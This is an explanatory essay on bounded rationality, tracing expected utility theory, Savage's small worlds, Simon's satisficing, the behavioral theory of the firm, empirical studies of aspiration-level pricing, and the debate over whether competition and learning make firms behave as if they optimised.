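# Bounded rationality: falling short of an ideal, or adapting to a changing environment?

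## The question and the ideal it concerns

Bounded rationality is decision-making by agents with limited knowledge, time and computing power. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon introduced the term in 1957 for his project of replacing the perfectly rational "economic man" with an agent that a real organism could be. Psychologists, philosophers, biologists and computer scientists have since adopted the idea. Hardly any of them believe that real agents are perfectly rational, but they disagree about how the perfectly rational agent is still useful. Many keep it as the standard and treat bounded rationality as perfect rationality reduced by these limits. Critics answer that people and organisations were never reduced copies of such an agent, and that we understand them better by studying how they adapt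 to complicated, changing surroundings.

Suppose a firm must decide whether to stake €10 million. If the stake rides on a fair coin, the firm loses the 10 million on tails and gains 20 million on heads. If the firm instead spends the money on launching a new kind of product, it might also lose the 10 million or gain 20 million. But customers might find a use for the product that nobody at the firm has imagined, and that use might open another market or make the firm's older products worthless. Nobody can list all the possible outcomes of the launch, so nobody can assign odds to them. More effort would not help if Dosi, Faillo and Marengo (2018) are right to argue in *Beyond "Bounded Rationality"* that a true innovation cannot have been on anyone's list of possible events before it happened.

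### Expected utility and what it demands

The lottery is easy. Expected utility theory treats it as a prospect, meaning a list of consequences with their probabilities, and gives each prospect *P* a value:

$$V(P) = \sum_i p_i \, u(x_i)$$

Here the *x*ᵢ are the consequences, the *p*ᵢ their probabilities, and *u* is the agent's utility function, which measures how much the agent wants each consequence. If every million counts as one unit of utility, the stake is worth ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = 5. Staying out is worth 0, so the firm should play. If the chance of losing rises to ⅔, the value drops to 0 and the firm is indifferent. A firm that would go bankrupt if it lost 10 million has a differently shaped *u* and may sensibly refuse even the fair coin.

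The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that the formula follows from conditions on an agent's preferences. The axiom of *ordering* requires that the agent can compare any two prospects (completeness), and that if it ranks *P* at least as high as *Q*, and *Q* at least as high as *R*, it also ranks *P* at least as high as *R* (transitivity). *Continuity*, also called the Archimedean axiom, requires that for any three prospects ranked from best to worst, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. The lottery with the worsened odds is such a mixture, since one chance in three of gaining 20 million, with a loss of 10 million otherwise, was exactly as good as the certainty of gaining and losing nothing. An agent would violate this axiom if it considered some loss so terrible that no odds could make up for it. *Independence*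 requires that an agent who prefers *P* to *Q* still prefer *P* when a coin toss decides whether it gets its choice or some third prospect.

An agent whose preferences satisfy all these axioms chooses as if it were maximising *V* for some utility function, even if it never calculates *V*. Some axioms are easier to defend than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls completeness more a mathematical convenience than a principle of rationality, and theorists have built respectable alternatives by dropping one axiom or another. Most models of bounded rationality are not among these alternatives, because they deal with how an agent reaches a decision, while the axioms constrain only which option it picks.

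To apply the formula to every decision, an agent must know every act open to it, every state the world might be in and the consequence of each act in each state. Its preferences must be consistent, and computation must cost it nothing. This last requirement is stronger than it looks. Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972), first published in 1954, extended expected utility to cases where nobody supplies the odds. In it, Savage points out that a person who believed everything that followed from the axioms of mathematics could give the ten-thousandth digit of π on request. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a sharper version he wrote in 1967, in which someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π must compute it to comply with the theory, even when the computing costs more than the prize. Savage suspected that any attempt to build the cost of thinking into the theory would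 end in paradox, but he could not prove it.

An agent that meets all these demands is the unbounded ideal, or the ideal for short. Dosi and colleagues call its way of deciding "Olympic rationality".

### Small worlds and large worlds

Savage was a statistician, and he introduced his framework with an omelette. Five good eggs are already in the bowl and a sixth, which may be rotten, lies beside it. The cook has three acts to choose from and there are two states of the world:

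| Act | The egg is good | The egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette | No omelette; five good eggs lost |
| Break it into a saucer first | Six-egg omelette; a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelette; a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette; one good egg lost | Five-egg omelette |

Savage defines a state as a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant, and an act as a function that assigns a consequence to every state. He also answers the obvious objections. If the cook does not know whether one rotten egg spoils the whole omelette, Savage splits each state in two, making four. If a spoiled omelette would force a further decision about breakfast, he includes that decision in the act, which becomes "break the egg into the bowl and, if the omelette is spoiled, have toast."

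Both answers make the table bigger, and nothing stops it growing. In the end the person has a single decision to make, a plan for the rest of life that covers every contingency. Savage summed up this approach with the proverb "Look before you leap" and contrasted it with "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". He wrote that looking before leaping, carried to its extreme, is "utterly ridiculous" because the task is far beyond human ability. Nobody can plan a picnic or play a game of chess that way. He nevertheless kept it as his subject because, he argued, people who cross their bridges as they come to them carve out a problem small enough that they can look before they leap within it. He called these problems small worlds. He had no rule for choosing them and doubted that a complete one existed, so he left the choice to judgement and experience.

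A person can choose a small world badly and still make consistent choices within it. In Savage's example, Jones can spend a thousand dollars on a sedan or a convertible, or keep the money. The consequences in this small world are really gambles, though we would normally treat them as certain. The convertible, which is more fragile, is worth buying only if Jones gets the long holiday in a warm place that he is hoping for, and neither car is a good buy if illness in the family is about to empty his savings.

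This matters because Savage reads an agent's probabilities off its choices among bets. Let Jones take a bet that pays the convertible, *h*, if some event *B* occurs, and the sedan, *g*, if it does not. The probability of *B* that his choices reveal is

$$Q(B) = P(B)\,\frac{E(h-g \mid B)}{E(h-g)}$$

where *P*(*B*) is the probability he would give to *B* if he could survey everything, and the *E* terms are expected differences in value between the two cars. Suppose that *B* is a warm summer, that *P*(*B*) is ½, and that the convertible beats the sedan by three units in a warm summer and by one in a cold one. The average difference is two units, so *Q*(*B*) comes to ½ × 3/2 = ¾. Jones's bets can all be consistent with one another and still overstate the chance of a warm summer by half.

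The two probabilities agree when the event does not affect how much better one prize is than the other. Savage noted that this is a safe assumption in an ordinary lottery, since the winning number affects people's lives only through the prize. It is not safe for the product launch, because whatever makes the product succeed or fail may also change what €20 million is worth to the firm. Savage thought the risk of being misled in practice was remote, but he could find no usable test for it that did not depend on knowledge of the whole "grand world", and he called this "ground for caution".

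He also admitted that the theory can show that a person's opinions conflict without showing which one to drop. Suppose someone believes that all thirty-two results of five coin tosses are equally likely, and also that four or five heads in five tosses are more likely than heads on the first two. These opinions conflict because the first implies probabilities of 6/32 and 8/32. The axioms require an agent's bets to be consistent with one another. The economist Ken Binmore (2017) makes the related point in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* that a roulette player who feels lucky can bet with perfect consistency on probabilities that have nothing to do with the wheel.

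Savage contrasted a small world with the grand world. The later term "large world" has a different meaning. In Binmore's *Making decisions in large worlds*, a world is large if it contains bridges that you cannot cross before you come to them. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Rational Learning* (2017) defines a large world more plainly, as one in which you do not know or anticipate everything that might turn out to be relevant. Savage's main trouble with the grand world was that it is too big to work through, though he also suspected that nobody could define it without vagueness. The firm with the new product has a harder problem, because some of the states are missing from its list. A faster computer helps when the list is too long, but it cannot supply the missing states. Binmore gives the example of Isaac Newton, whom nobody would blame for failing to consider that velocities near the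 speed of light do not simply add up.

How strictly Savage meant to confine his theory to small worlds is debatable. Binmore reads "utterly ridiculous" as a ban on using it anywhere else. That is stronger than the original passage, in which Savage ridicules a principle taken to its extreme and then defends it as an idealisation. Still, people on both sides of the debate accept the limit. Savage's son, who defends the axioms in *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), also says that his father meant them to yield optimal choices only in small worlds. They still disagree about how much of life falls outside small worlds, and what to do there.

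### Four uses of the ideal

Whether any of this counts against the ideal depends on what the ideal is used for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes descriptive theories, which explain or predict what people do, from normative theories, which set the standard for judging it, and prescriptive theories, which recommend what agents with particular abilities should do. In its example from arithmetic, the axioms of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano are the standard for adding whole numbers. They do not describe how people think when they add up a bill, and they are unsuitable for teaching six-year-olds. A good course for children differs from a good course for adults, even though the standard is the same for both. Yet a psychologist who studies how children add already relies on the standard, because without it nobody could say that the children were trying to add.

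Authors use "normative" and "descriptive" inconsistently. Savage calls his theory normative when he applies it to his own choices, while Binmore calls the same theory descriptive because he takes it to describe an idealised decision-maker. It is safer to ask what the ideal is used for. An economist who models shoppers as maximisers uses it to describe behaviour. A psychologist who counts departures from the axioms as errors uses it to measure behaviour. A consultant who has a client list the options, estimate the odds and multiply uses it to advise. An engineer who builds a program to maximise some quantity uses it as a design target, and there is no behaviour to describe until the program is built.

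People regularly accept one of these uses and reject another. Savage thought his postulates "crude and shallow" as a prediction of what people do, but he wanted them "to police my own decisions". If he caught himself preferring *f* to *g*, *g* to *h* and *h* to *f*, he felt the discomfort of having contradicted himself, and on reflection he could easily give up one of the three preferences. Binmore recounts that Savage also revised his choices in Paris, after the French economist Maurice Allais had led him into inconsistent ones. Economists who follow Milton Friedman do nearly the opposite, describing people as if they maximised and making no claim about how anybody thinks. Dosi and colleagues reject the ideal as a description, but they grant that measuring an agent's distance from it is useful in quite a few cases. Binmore would keep Savage's theory as a modelling tool and give up only the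 claim that it is the one rational way to decide in all situations. In much of the argument over bounded rationality, people attack one use of the ideal and are answered with a defence of another.

The field divides roughly into two camps, which Katsikopoulos (2014), in *Bounded rationality*, calls the "idealistic" and the "pragmatic" culture. The labels are not quite neutral, since he also calls the idealistic culture's story about people "frustrating".

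Researchers in the idealistic culture build their models on normative axioms and assume that people try to optimise. They leave out psychological processes, let model parameters vary freely, and aim to explain behaviour. There is a good case for this approach. A standard that does not depend on the agent lets researchers compare very different agents and work out how much an agent loses by a mistake. The theory can also accommodate many limits on agents. For example, a shopper who seems careless for stopping after three shops may have maximised subject to constraints, once time and bus fares are counted. If an axiom proves too strong, theorists can weaken it and keep the rest of the mathematics.

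Researchers in the pragmatic culture start from empirical facts and assume that people look for an option that is good enough. They model the steps by which someone reaches a decision, fix the parameters in advance, and test their models' predictions against those of rival models from both cultures. They can appeal to Simon, who asked for a kind of rational behaviour compatible with the information and computing power that organisms actually have, in the environments where they live. His favourite example was chess, where a player would have to evaluate more positions than there are molecules in the universe to compute the best move exactly. People still play well, and a definition of the best move does not explain how they do it. A pragmatist can still use the ideal as a measure, since a win at chess is a win however the player found it. Dosi and colleagues go further and argue that where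 novelty keeps arriving, nobody can even say what full rationality would be.

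## Satisficing and the adaptive firm, 1947–1963

Simon came to the subject through the study of administration. In *Administrative Behavior* (1947) he wanted to explain how people in organisations decide. It matters who reports to whom and who receives which figures, because people in a firm know only part of what is going on and have time to think about only part of what they know. If they all knew every option and could work out the best one, as the ideal assumes, these arrangements would hardly matter and Simon would have had very little to explain. He called people's actual behaviour "intendedly" rational, since they try to serve their goals but succeed only within limits.

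In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon tried to describe how such people choose. He admitted that he relied on "casual empiricism" because psychologists did not yet know enough about choice to give him anything better.

### Choosing what is good enough

Simon's agent has a set of possible actions but considers only some of them. Each action *a* can lead to any outcome in a set *S*ₐ, and *V*(*s*) is the payoff from outcome *s*. The ideal has the same parts, but it also requires a complete ranking of the payoffs and, when outcomes are uncertain, usually a probability for each. Simon saw no evidence that anyone performs these calculations in a choice of any complexity. His main simplification was to let *V* take only two values, 1 for a satisfactory outcome and 0 for an unsatisfactory one. The agent picks out a set *S*′ of satisfactory outcomes and then looks for an action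 that can lead only to them:

$$V(s) = 1 \ \text{ for every } s \in S', \qquad S_a \subseteq S'$$

Someone selling a house might decide to accept any offer of $15,000 or more. Simon called this figure the seller's aspiration level, a term he took from psychology. Once such an offer arrives, more information cannot improve the choice, because the seller counts all such offers as equally good. In 1956 Simon called this satisficing, which means searching until an option meets the aspiration level and then taking it.

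One objection to satisficing is that a rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, even if both are satisfactory. Simon replied that the seller may never have both offers at once. If buyers arrive one at a time, the seller has to accept or refuse $16,000 without knowing whether anyone will offer more. He also replied that extra money may matter much less once the price is high enough, so that a two-valued payoff, satisfactory or unsatisfactory, is a fair approximation to a smoother one. This second reply treats satisficing as approximate maximising, whereas the first concerns what the seller can know when an offer arrives.

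Simon tried to measure how much work the simplification saves in chess. Eight moves by each player allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations. He took two positions from the middle of a game and looked for moves that led to a clearly won position, checking the opponent's possible replies. He had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play for each. But he noted that the method works only if a player can recognise a good share of the winning positions as winning.

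The same device handles choices with several goals. A person comparing two jobs may care about salary, climate, the work itself and its prestige, but have no rate for trading one against another, which the classical theory requires. Simon's chooser sets a minimum for each and accepts a job that meets them all. A group can do the same if each member states the minimum they would accept.

This procedure may turn up no acceptable option, or dozens. To handle the second case, Simon had the agent examine options one at a time and take the first acceptable one. If no option is acceptable, the aspiration level falls until one is, and if acceptable options are easy to find, it rises. An agent can also respond to failure by considering actions it had previously ignored. Simon described agents that rely more on this second response as more persistent. He had seen people respond this way when he gave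 students and friends a problem about a hot-dog stand. One choice could lead to either a very large profit or ruin, and nobody could compute the odds. People were extremely reluctant to stick to the options he had given them and tried to invent safer ones.

In an appendix, Simon worked out what a maximising house seller would do. Each day, the right acceptance price equals what the seller can expect to get by refusing that day's offers and setting the best prices from the next day on. If the house is certain to sell by some final day, the seller can start there and calculate backwards. But the seller must know the probability distribution of offers for every remaining day, which ordinary sellers do not. Simon's ordinary seller starts with a high price and adjusts it as offers come in, until someone meets it.

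### A forager and its surroundings

The 1955 paper dealt with the chooser, and Simon promised a sequel on the environment. The sequel, *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956), is about an animal that must find food before its stores run out. The animal wanders until it sees food, then goes straight to it.

The chance that such an animal starves is easy to work out if the landscape is a network of branching paths. Let *p* be the share of junctions that have food, scattered at random, and let *d* paths lead onward from each junction. The animal can see *v* moves ahead and can make *H* moves on a full stomach. Each move brings *d*ᵛ new junctions into view. The animal must spot food while it still has *v* moves left to reach it, so it gets *H* − *v* looks. The probability *Q* that all of them fail is

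$$Q = (1-p)^{(H-v)\,d^{v}}$$

The table gives some results for invented landscapes in which three paths lead on from every junction.

| Share of junctions with food | Moves the animal can see ahead | Moves on a full stomach | Chance of starving before the next meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 64 | 19% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 128 | 3.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4 | 64 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 64 | Less than one in a million |
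| 1 in 5,000 | 5 | 64 | 5.7% |

Seeing one move further helps an animal more than doubling the size of its stomach, because vision is an exponent of *d* in the formula. An animal with a 0.8% risk of starving at each meal will more likely than not starve within a hundred meals, but one that can see five moves ahead is practically safe. *Simon’s satisficing forager model on a lattice*, a computer version of the model, also shows that vision and moving directly are important where resources are fairly rare.

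The animal needs no utility function or probabilities, and it never compares one heap of food with another. It lives well because its eyesight and its stores suit the spacing of the food. The last row of the table shows how much it depends on its surroundings, since the same rule becomes dangerous for the same animal when food is five times as rare. The formula also assumes that the food is evenly scattered. If it were all in one valley, most animals that started elsewhere would die, even at the same average density.

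Simon later made a similar point about an ant. In *The Psychology of Thinking*, he describes watching an ant cross a beach and sketching its path. A friend shown the unlabelled sketch might take it for the track of a skier or of a boat sailing upwind. The ant is only heading home, and its path is complicated because it has to go around the obstacles on the beach.

### Whether satisficing presupposes the ideal

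Critics who say that bounded rationality still uses the ideal as its standard can quote Simon in their support. In a later edition of *Administrative Behavior* he wrote that people satisfice because they "have not the wits to maximize". In 1955 he described human efforts at rationality as an "extremely crude and simplified approximation" to global rationality. Even in the 1956 paper, which stresses how much the forager's success depends on its environment, he wrote that the adaptiveness of organisms "falls far short of the ideal".

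Yet the procedure itself does not involve a maximum. The house seller can follow it, and an observer can check that the seller has done so, without knowing the best price obtainable. The aspiration level comes from experience with earlier offers.

Judging how well the seller did requires a further standard, and Simon considered this problem in 1955. He distinguished how an organism should behave given its limits from how greater abilities would let it do better, "judged from the mountain-top of a more complete model". In a footnote he added that one might judge it instead by the survival value of the way it chooses. That standard suits the forager, because one can tell whether it starves without knowing the shortest route between the heaps of food.

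Simon did not entirely abandon the ideal as a standard. He wrote that to decide which of two procedures is more rational, we usually have to construct a broader criterion that treats both as approximations. This is a significant concession to those who measure rationality against the ideal, but the broader criterion need not be the unbounded ideal itself. For example, we can rank two foragers by how often they starve without describing a perfect forager.

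In 1990 Simon compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors whose blades are the structure of the task environment and the computational abilities of the actor. His remark about wits covers only the actor's abilities. It fits chess well enough, since a best move exists and nobody can compute it, but not the house sale, where the seller does not know the distribution of future offers and a cleverer seller might not know it either.

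Later researchers divided along much the same line. In *Satisficing*, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) survey more than sixty years of work in economics, psychology and management and find two traditions. Researchers in the first study risk, where the probabilities are known. They model satisficing within the neoclassical framework, where it typically does worse than optimising. Researchers in the second study uncertainty, where the probabilities are unknown. The first group's results are little guide to how well satisficing works for a seller who doesn't know the odds.

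### The firm that searches when it fails

Simon hoped his model of a limited chooser would make a theory of organisations possible. He and the political scientist James March took up the task in *Organizations* (1958). In their account, people at work mostly follow established programmes and start looking for alternatives when the results disappoint them. March and the economist Richard Cyert then applied the approach to business decisions in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963).

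Cyert and March describe the firm as a coalition of people who want different things. The sales department, for instance, wants full warehouses, while finance wants less money tied up in stock. Each department works to its own target, and nobody combines these wishes into one utility function. Managers attend to the targets one after another, so they seldom confront the conflict and never really settle it. Cyert and March call this *quasi-resolution of conflict*. It resembles Simon's 1955 treatment of groups, in which a decision is acceptable if every member gets some minimum.

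The firm also practises *uncertainty avoidance*. Its managers would rather respond to last month's sales than forecast next year's. Where they can, they make the future more predictable by signing long contracts or following their industry's pricing customs.

When the firm misses a target, its managers begin what Cyert and March called *problemistic search*, and they stop when they find an acceptable remedy. They look first near the symptom and for remedies close to what they already do. If sales fall in one region, they look at that region's sales staff before asking whether the product is out of date. A maximising firm would look for improvements whenever they were worth the cost, including in good years.

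*Organisational learning* changes the targets, the things managers pay attention to and the places where they search. Cyert and March made the aspiration level a weighted average:

$$G_t = a_1 G_{t-1} + a_2 E_{t-1} + a_3 C_{t-1}$$

Here *G* is the firm's goal, *E* is what it achieved and *C* is what comparable firms achieved. The weights add up to one. Suppose a firm aimed for a return of 10%, earned 6% and saw its rivals earn 9%. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, its next target is 8.6%. If neither its own results nor its rivals' change, the target gradually settles at 7.2%. The firm keeps missing that target, so it has a reason to keep searching. A firm that compared itself only with its own past would eventually be content with 6%. An adaptive firm can therefore close the gap between its target and its results by improving the results or by lowering the target.

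Cyert and March tested part of the theory on prices in a department store. For ordinary goods, their model adds a customary mark-up to the wholesale cost and adjusts the result to a customary price ending. Other rules cover sales and markdowns on goods that customers have not bought. Most of the model's prices matched the store's actual prices to the cent. This is good evidence about how the staff set prices, since the model includes no estimate of demand and no search for the most profitable price. It is weaker evidence that the prices were unprofitable, or even that they differed from what a maximiser would charge, because a mark-up can become customary after it has proved profitable.

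Many economists paid little attention to this work. In his 1978 Nobel lecture, Simon complained that theories of how people and firms actually make decisions were still "rather weak and backward". He said that many, perhaps most, of the people working on them were sociologists, psychologists or political scientists. Some distinguished economists, including Milton Friedman, had been willing to let them do this work as long as they did not call it economics.

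### Testing aspiration levels

If the theory is right, firms should make risky changes more readily when they fall short of their aspirations. The organisation theorist Henrich Greve tested this in 1998 on American radio stations, for which changing format is seriously risky because it may drive away existing listeners. He used each station's past performance and the performance of other stations as its aspiration levels. Stations became less likely to change format as their performance rose above these levels. This result does not show whether the stations that changed were wise to do so.

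In *How heuristic pricing shapes the aggregate market*, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2025) studied a case much closer to Simon's house sale, that of German used-car dealers, who set a price without knowing what the next customer will pay. For fifteen months from December 2010, they followed every BMW 320 and 730 that professional sellers offered on a large online platform. They treated cars as matching if 27 advertised attributes were the same, and could trace the full price history of 16,356 cars from 628 dealers.

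Artinger and Gigerenzer describe a dealer's rule with three numbers: how high the price starts within the range for matching cars, how long the dealer holds it, and how far the dealer then lowers it. The average dealer started a little below the middle of the range. Dealers who changed their prices waited 33 days on average before doing so and cut them by 3.4%. When a price changed, it went down 97% of the time. Here is how the dealers divided:

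| Pricing pattern | Dealers | Share of cars |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the price at fixed intervals | 320 | 64% |
| Lower the price at shorter and shorter intervals | 171 | 31% |
| Never change the price | 117 | 3% |
| No clear pattern | 20 | 2% |

Artinger and Gigerenzer count the first three groups as users of an aspiration-level rule, which gives their headline figure of 97%. Including dealers who never change a price is generous, since a fixed price shows no adjustment to failure. Without them the figure is 78%, although the remaining dealers account for 95% of the cars. Artinger and Gigerenzer also interviewed 55 dealers, and 88% said they consider a new price after a fixed interval. Only 6% said they change a price when they notice a shift in the market or in their costs.

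The pricing rule explains what the researchers call the "cheap twin paradox". For 14% of the cars, the same dealership offered a matching car at a different price on the same day. If one twin has been on the lot longer, the dealer has already cut its price but is not yet due to cut the other's.

Some evidence also suggests that dealers fit the rule to their surroundings. A dealer with many potential buyers nearby can find out sooner that a price is too high, and can watch more competitors. Dealers held their prices for about 3% less time for each additional competitor in the region, and for about 3% less for every additional 100 inhabitants per square kilometre. But the features of the local market explained only about 3% of the variation in how long dealers held their prices, and the number of competitors had no detectable effect on the starting price.

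Artinger and Gigerenzer compared the rule with a 1980 model by the economist Hal Varian. In that model, some customers know every price and others do not, and a maximising firm varies its price at random. The model describes the market as a whole quite well. As it predicts, both the average price and the spread of prices rose with the number of matching cars on offer. But it describes nearly all the dealers badly, because a dealer who picked prices at random would raise them about as often as lower them, and the dealers did not do this.

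The researchers estimate that the dealers earned a profit of 18% per car and would have earned 7% with Varian's random pricing. This comparison is the weakest part of the study. They set the cost of a car at 77.7% of the average final price of matching cars and deduct another 0.1% for each day on the lot. Since the cars stood on the lot for 37 days on average, these assumptions alone leave a profit of about 18.6%, almost regardless of how the dealers chose their prices. The formula for Varian's strategy also divides the profit margin by the number of competing offers, because the firms in his model share a pool of customers, while the estimate for the dealers treats every car as sold at its last posted price. The comparison therefore does not establish that satisficing was more profitable. Artinger and Gigerenzer call it "first evidence" and want to see the rule compared with computer-intensive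 pricing methods, which would be a harder test.

Aspiration levels may work differently for buyers, whose surroundings include sellers trying to get more money out of them. *The Consumer's Reservation Price as an Adaptive Aspiration Level* (van Baal, 2026) reports an online experiment, with more than 400 people from the general population, on how the most a shopper will pay changes during a search. In van Baal's model, this limit moves towards the lowest price the shopper has seen so far. He gives the example of a woman who wants to pay at most €600 for a refrigerator. She finds one for €800 and raises her limit to €700. The next shop charges €1,000, so €800 is still the lowest price she has seen, and she raises her limit to €750. These figures fit a rule of moving halfway to the lowest known price each time. She ends up buying the refrigerator for €720, 20% above her original limit.

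Van Baal reports that the model explains the participants' changing limits well. A changing limit does not by itself rule out maximising, because an optimal searcher who did not know the distribution of prices could also revise the limit while learning. But that searcher would need far more elaborate calculations than van Baal's shopper, who only has to remember the lowest price so far. The simple rule also has a drawback that Simon's forager never faced. When sellers charge more, shoppers become willing to pay more, at least for a while. Van Baal argues that competition can protect them, because a seller who tries to exploit this may lose the sale to a cheaper rival.

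## Whether competition makes behaviour optimal, 1950–2006

Economists knew long before Cyert and March visited their department store that many businesses price by custom. In 1939 Robert Hall and Charles Hitch reported that business people set prices by a rule of thumb based on their full costs, whereas a maximiser would compare what one more unit adds to costs with what it adds to revenue. Levallois (2008), in *One Analogy Can Hide Another*, recounts the long controversy that followed. Some economists accepted Hall and Hitch's facts but held that competition makes firms behave as if they maximised, whatever managers think they are doing. If they are right, adaptation leads to the ideal, and economists can assume maximisation from the start to predict where firms end up.

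This as-if argument combines three claims, each of which can be true when the others are false. The first, about prediction, is that a theory that predicts well doesn't need to describe accurately how people decide. The second, about selection, is that firms that fail to maximise lose money and disappear. The third, about learning, is that people who keep adjusting their behaviour in stable conditions end up close to the optimum.

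### Alchian's survivors

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the economist Armen Alchian brought natural selection into the controversy as a way to do without the assumption that firms maximise profits. When the future is uncertain, each action has a range of possible outcomes, and the ranges overlap. One action may have a higher average profit and another a narrower spread, and Alchian thought it nonsensical to ask which of these is the maximum. A firm may prefer one range to the other, but it cannot base that preference on the goal of maximising profits.

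He then asked what an economist could predict if nobody had any foresight. Suppose thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they have picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where people will still be driving tomorrow. If the petrol moves to another road, the traffic moves too, although no traveller has changed course. A rise in wages can have a similar effect. Even if no employer adjusts his workforce, the firms that happen to use less labour now have lower costs than the others. More of them survive, so the average firm ends up using less labour. Employers' truthful answers to a questionnaire about their habits would not reveal this change.

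In Alchian's account, a firm needs positive profits to survive, which is a much weaker condition than maximum profits. It has to beat its actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone in it is loafing. A firm that has survived for a long time isn't necessarily well run either, because it may have been lucky. Alchian illustrated this with an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the winner of the first toss has lost his lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing.

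Alchian also doubted trial and error. A nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks can climb to the top of one rock, but it may have to go down again to reach the top of the mound. Later writers describe this difficulty as a rugged fitness landscape. Trial and error is even harder in a changing environment, because a firm cannot tell whether it has improved by comparing this year's result with last year's. Firms in that position imitate whatever seems to have worked for others, which is how he explained customary mark-ups.

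According to Levallois, both evolutionary economists and defenders of maximisation admire the article. It supports the evolutionary economists' view more strongly. Alchian thought that selection might push survivors towards an optimum if conditions stayed the same for long enough, but he warned that an economist who expects firms' responses to converge on what they would have chosen with perfect foresight may be "pushing his luck too far".

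### Friedman's billiard player

In a 1953 essay, Milton Friedman drew the bolder conclusion that firms behave as if they knew their costs and the demand for their products and had calculated the most profitable price. He compared them to an expert billiard player, who makes his shots as if he knew the geometry and could solve the equations in his head. We believe this of the player, Friedman argued, because he would not be an expert if he could not somehow get much the same results. Likewise, a firm that did much worse than if it had made the calculation would probably not stay in business for long. Friedman considered it more important evidence that economists had applied the hypothesis countless times and nobody had managed to contradict it, though he admitted that this record was extremely hard to document.

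The claim about prediction is reasonable within limits. Friedman himself stated the main one, which is that a theory must include a list of the cases in which it works. The formula for a body falling in a vacuum, for example, works for a ball dropped from a roof but not for a feather. Economists who assume maximisation should therefore provide such a list. For Varian's model of random pricing, it would include the average price of used BMWs but exclude the behaviour of nearly all dealers.

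A successful prediction may also be weak evidence that anyone is maximising. Bhui, Dorst and colleagues, in *The roots of rationality*, point out that even people who choose at random will generally buy less of a good when its price rises, because they can afford less of it. Suppose shoppers divide €12 between bread and cheese at random. On average they spend €6 on cheese. If the price of a piece rises from €2 to €3, they buy two pieces on average instead of three. An economist who assumed that the shoppers maximise utility could predict this fall correctly, even though they choose at random.

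### Learning in settled conditions

The billiard player has practised similar shots thousands of times and seen immediately where each ball went. The economist Robert Lucas relied on this kind of experience in "Adaptive Behavior and Economic Theory" (1986). Zeckhauser (1986) quotes his position in *Comments*, published in the same journal issue. Lucas conceded that economics does not usefully model how people arrive at their decision rules. In his view, economics studies rules that are "steady states of some adaptive process", which people have found to work in a range of situations and no longer revise much. His evidence included an experiment in which pigeons' choices came to satisfy an axiom of consumer theory.

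Zeckhauser thought Lucas had made his case for the situations he chose, but questioned how widely it applied. He asked whether people, in much richer and faster-changing surroundings, can do as well as pigeons. He expected the rational model to work best where decisions recur and the alternatives are clear. He had found that many Harvard professors had spent less than an hour choosing among their retirement plans, a decision they have little chance to learn by repetition.

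Even in settled conditions, learning can fail when people's forecasts affect what they are forecasting. The economist Margaret Bray studied a market in which people expect the average of all past prices, *m*, and the next price depends on what they expect:

$$p_t = a + b\,m_{t-1} + u_t$$

Here *u* is random noise with an average of zero. People have *rational expectations* if their forecast equals the average price it produces, which happens at *m*\* = *a*/(1 − *b*). With *a* = 10 and *b* = 0.5, *m*\* is 20. If people expect 12, the price averages 16, which pulls their forecast up towards 20. With *a* = −10 and *b* = 1.5, *m*\* is also 20, but if people expect 22, the price averages 23, which pushes their forecast further from 20. According to QuantEcon, an online course in computational economics, learning converges in Bray's model only if *b* is less than 1.

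Convergence can also be extremely slow. Ignoring noise, the forecast error after *t* periods is roughly proportional to *t* raised to the power −(1 − *b*). Halving the error takes four times as much experience if *b* = 0.5 and about a thousand times as much if *b* = 0.9. In the second case, a market with one year of records would need about a thousand years of them. Until people's beliefs converge, averaging is also not the best way to forecast. As QuantEcon explains, it suits a price that varies around a fixed mean, but the mean keeps moving while people revise their beliefs.

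Critics of research into such learning object that rational people would never make systematic forecasting errors. Eusepi and Preston (2023) reply that this misunderstands the research, which is meant to set a lower bound on rationality as much as an upper one. People who average past prices are far from the ideal, but they do respond to their mistakes.

### What selection has to work with

From the 1960s onwards, the economist Sidney Winter asked what would have to be true for selection to work as claimed. Some firm must already be using the optimal rule, because selection can only choose among the rules that firms try. Dosi and colleagues, citing Winter's critique, think this very unlikely when there are infinitely many alternatives. A firm must also keep its rule long enough for its profits to reflect it, and it must expand when it does well. If managers change their methods every month,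 this month's profits will come from a method they have already dropped.

Selection also requires better decisions to earn higher profits. Zeckhauser said that it works where "poaching" is possible, meaning that more rational competitors can take business from less rational ones. A big chain can put a variety store that prices its goods badly out of business. But nobody can profit from a professor's neglected retirement plan, so competition doesn't correct it.

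Sometimes a rational competitor does better by going along with other people's mistakes. In a game that Bhui and colleagues describe, each player tries to guess two-thirds of the average guess. If all the players are rational, and know that the others are, everybody guesses 0. But if most players pick numbers between 0 and 100 at random, the average is about 50, so a rational player who expects this guesses about 33. Similarly, investors who know that a share is overpriced may buy it, hoping to sell before the price falls. Bhui and colleagues contrast this with a business that is worth entering only if few others do. There, a rational player gains by doing the opposite of everyone else, which cancels out other people's mistakes.

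Finally, selection needs time. Suppose firms with a better rule start with 1% of a market and grow 2% a year faster than the rest. They will need about 230 years to reach half the market, or almost fifty years if they grow 10% a year faster, and the rule must remain the better one throughout. Dosi and colleagues therefore argue that anyone who uses the as-if argument bears the burden of proving that a realistic process of selection converges. They report that outside very special cases the results are mostly negative, with populations cycling endlessly or settling in a state that depends on their early history.

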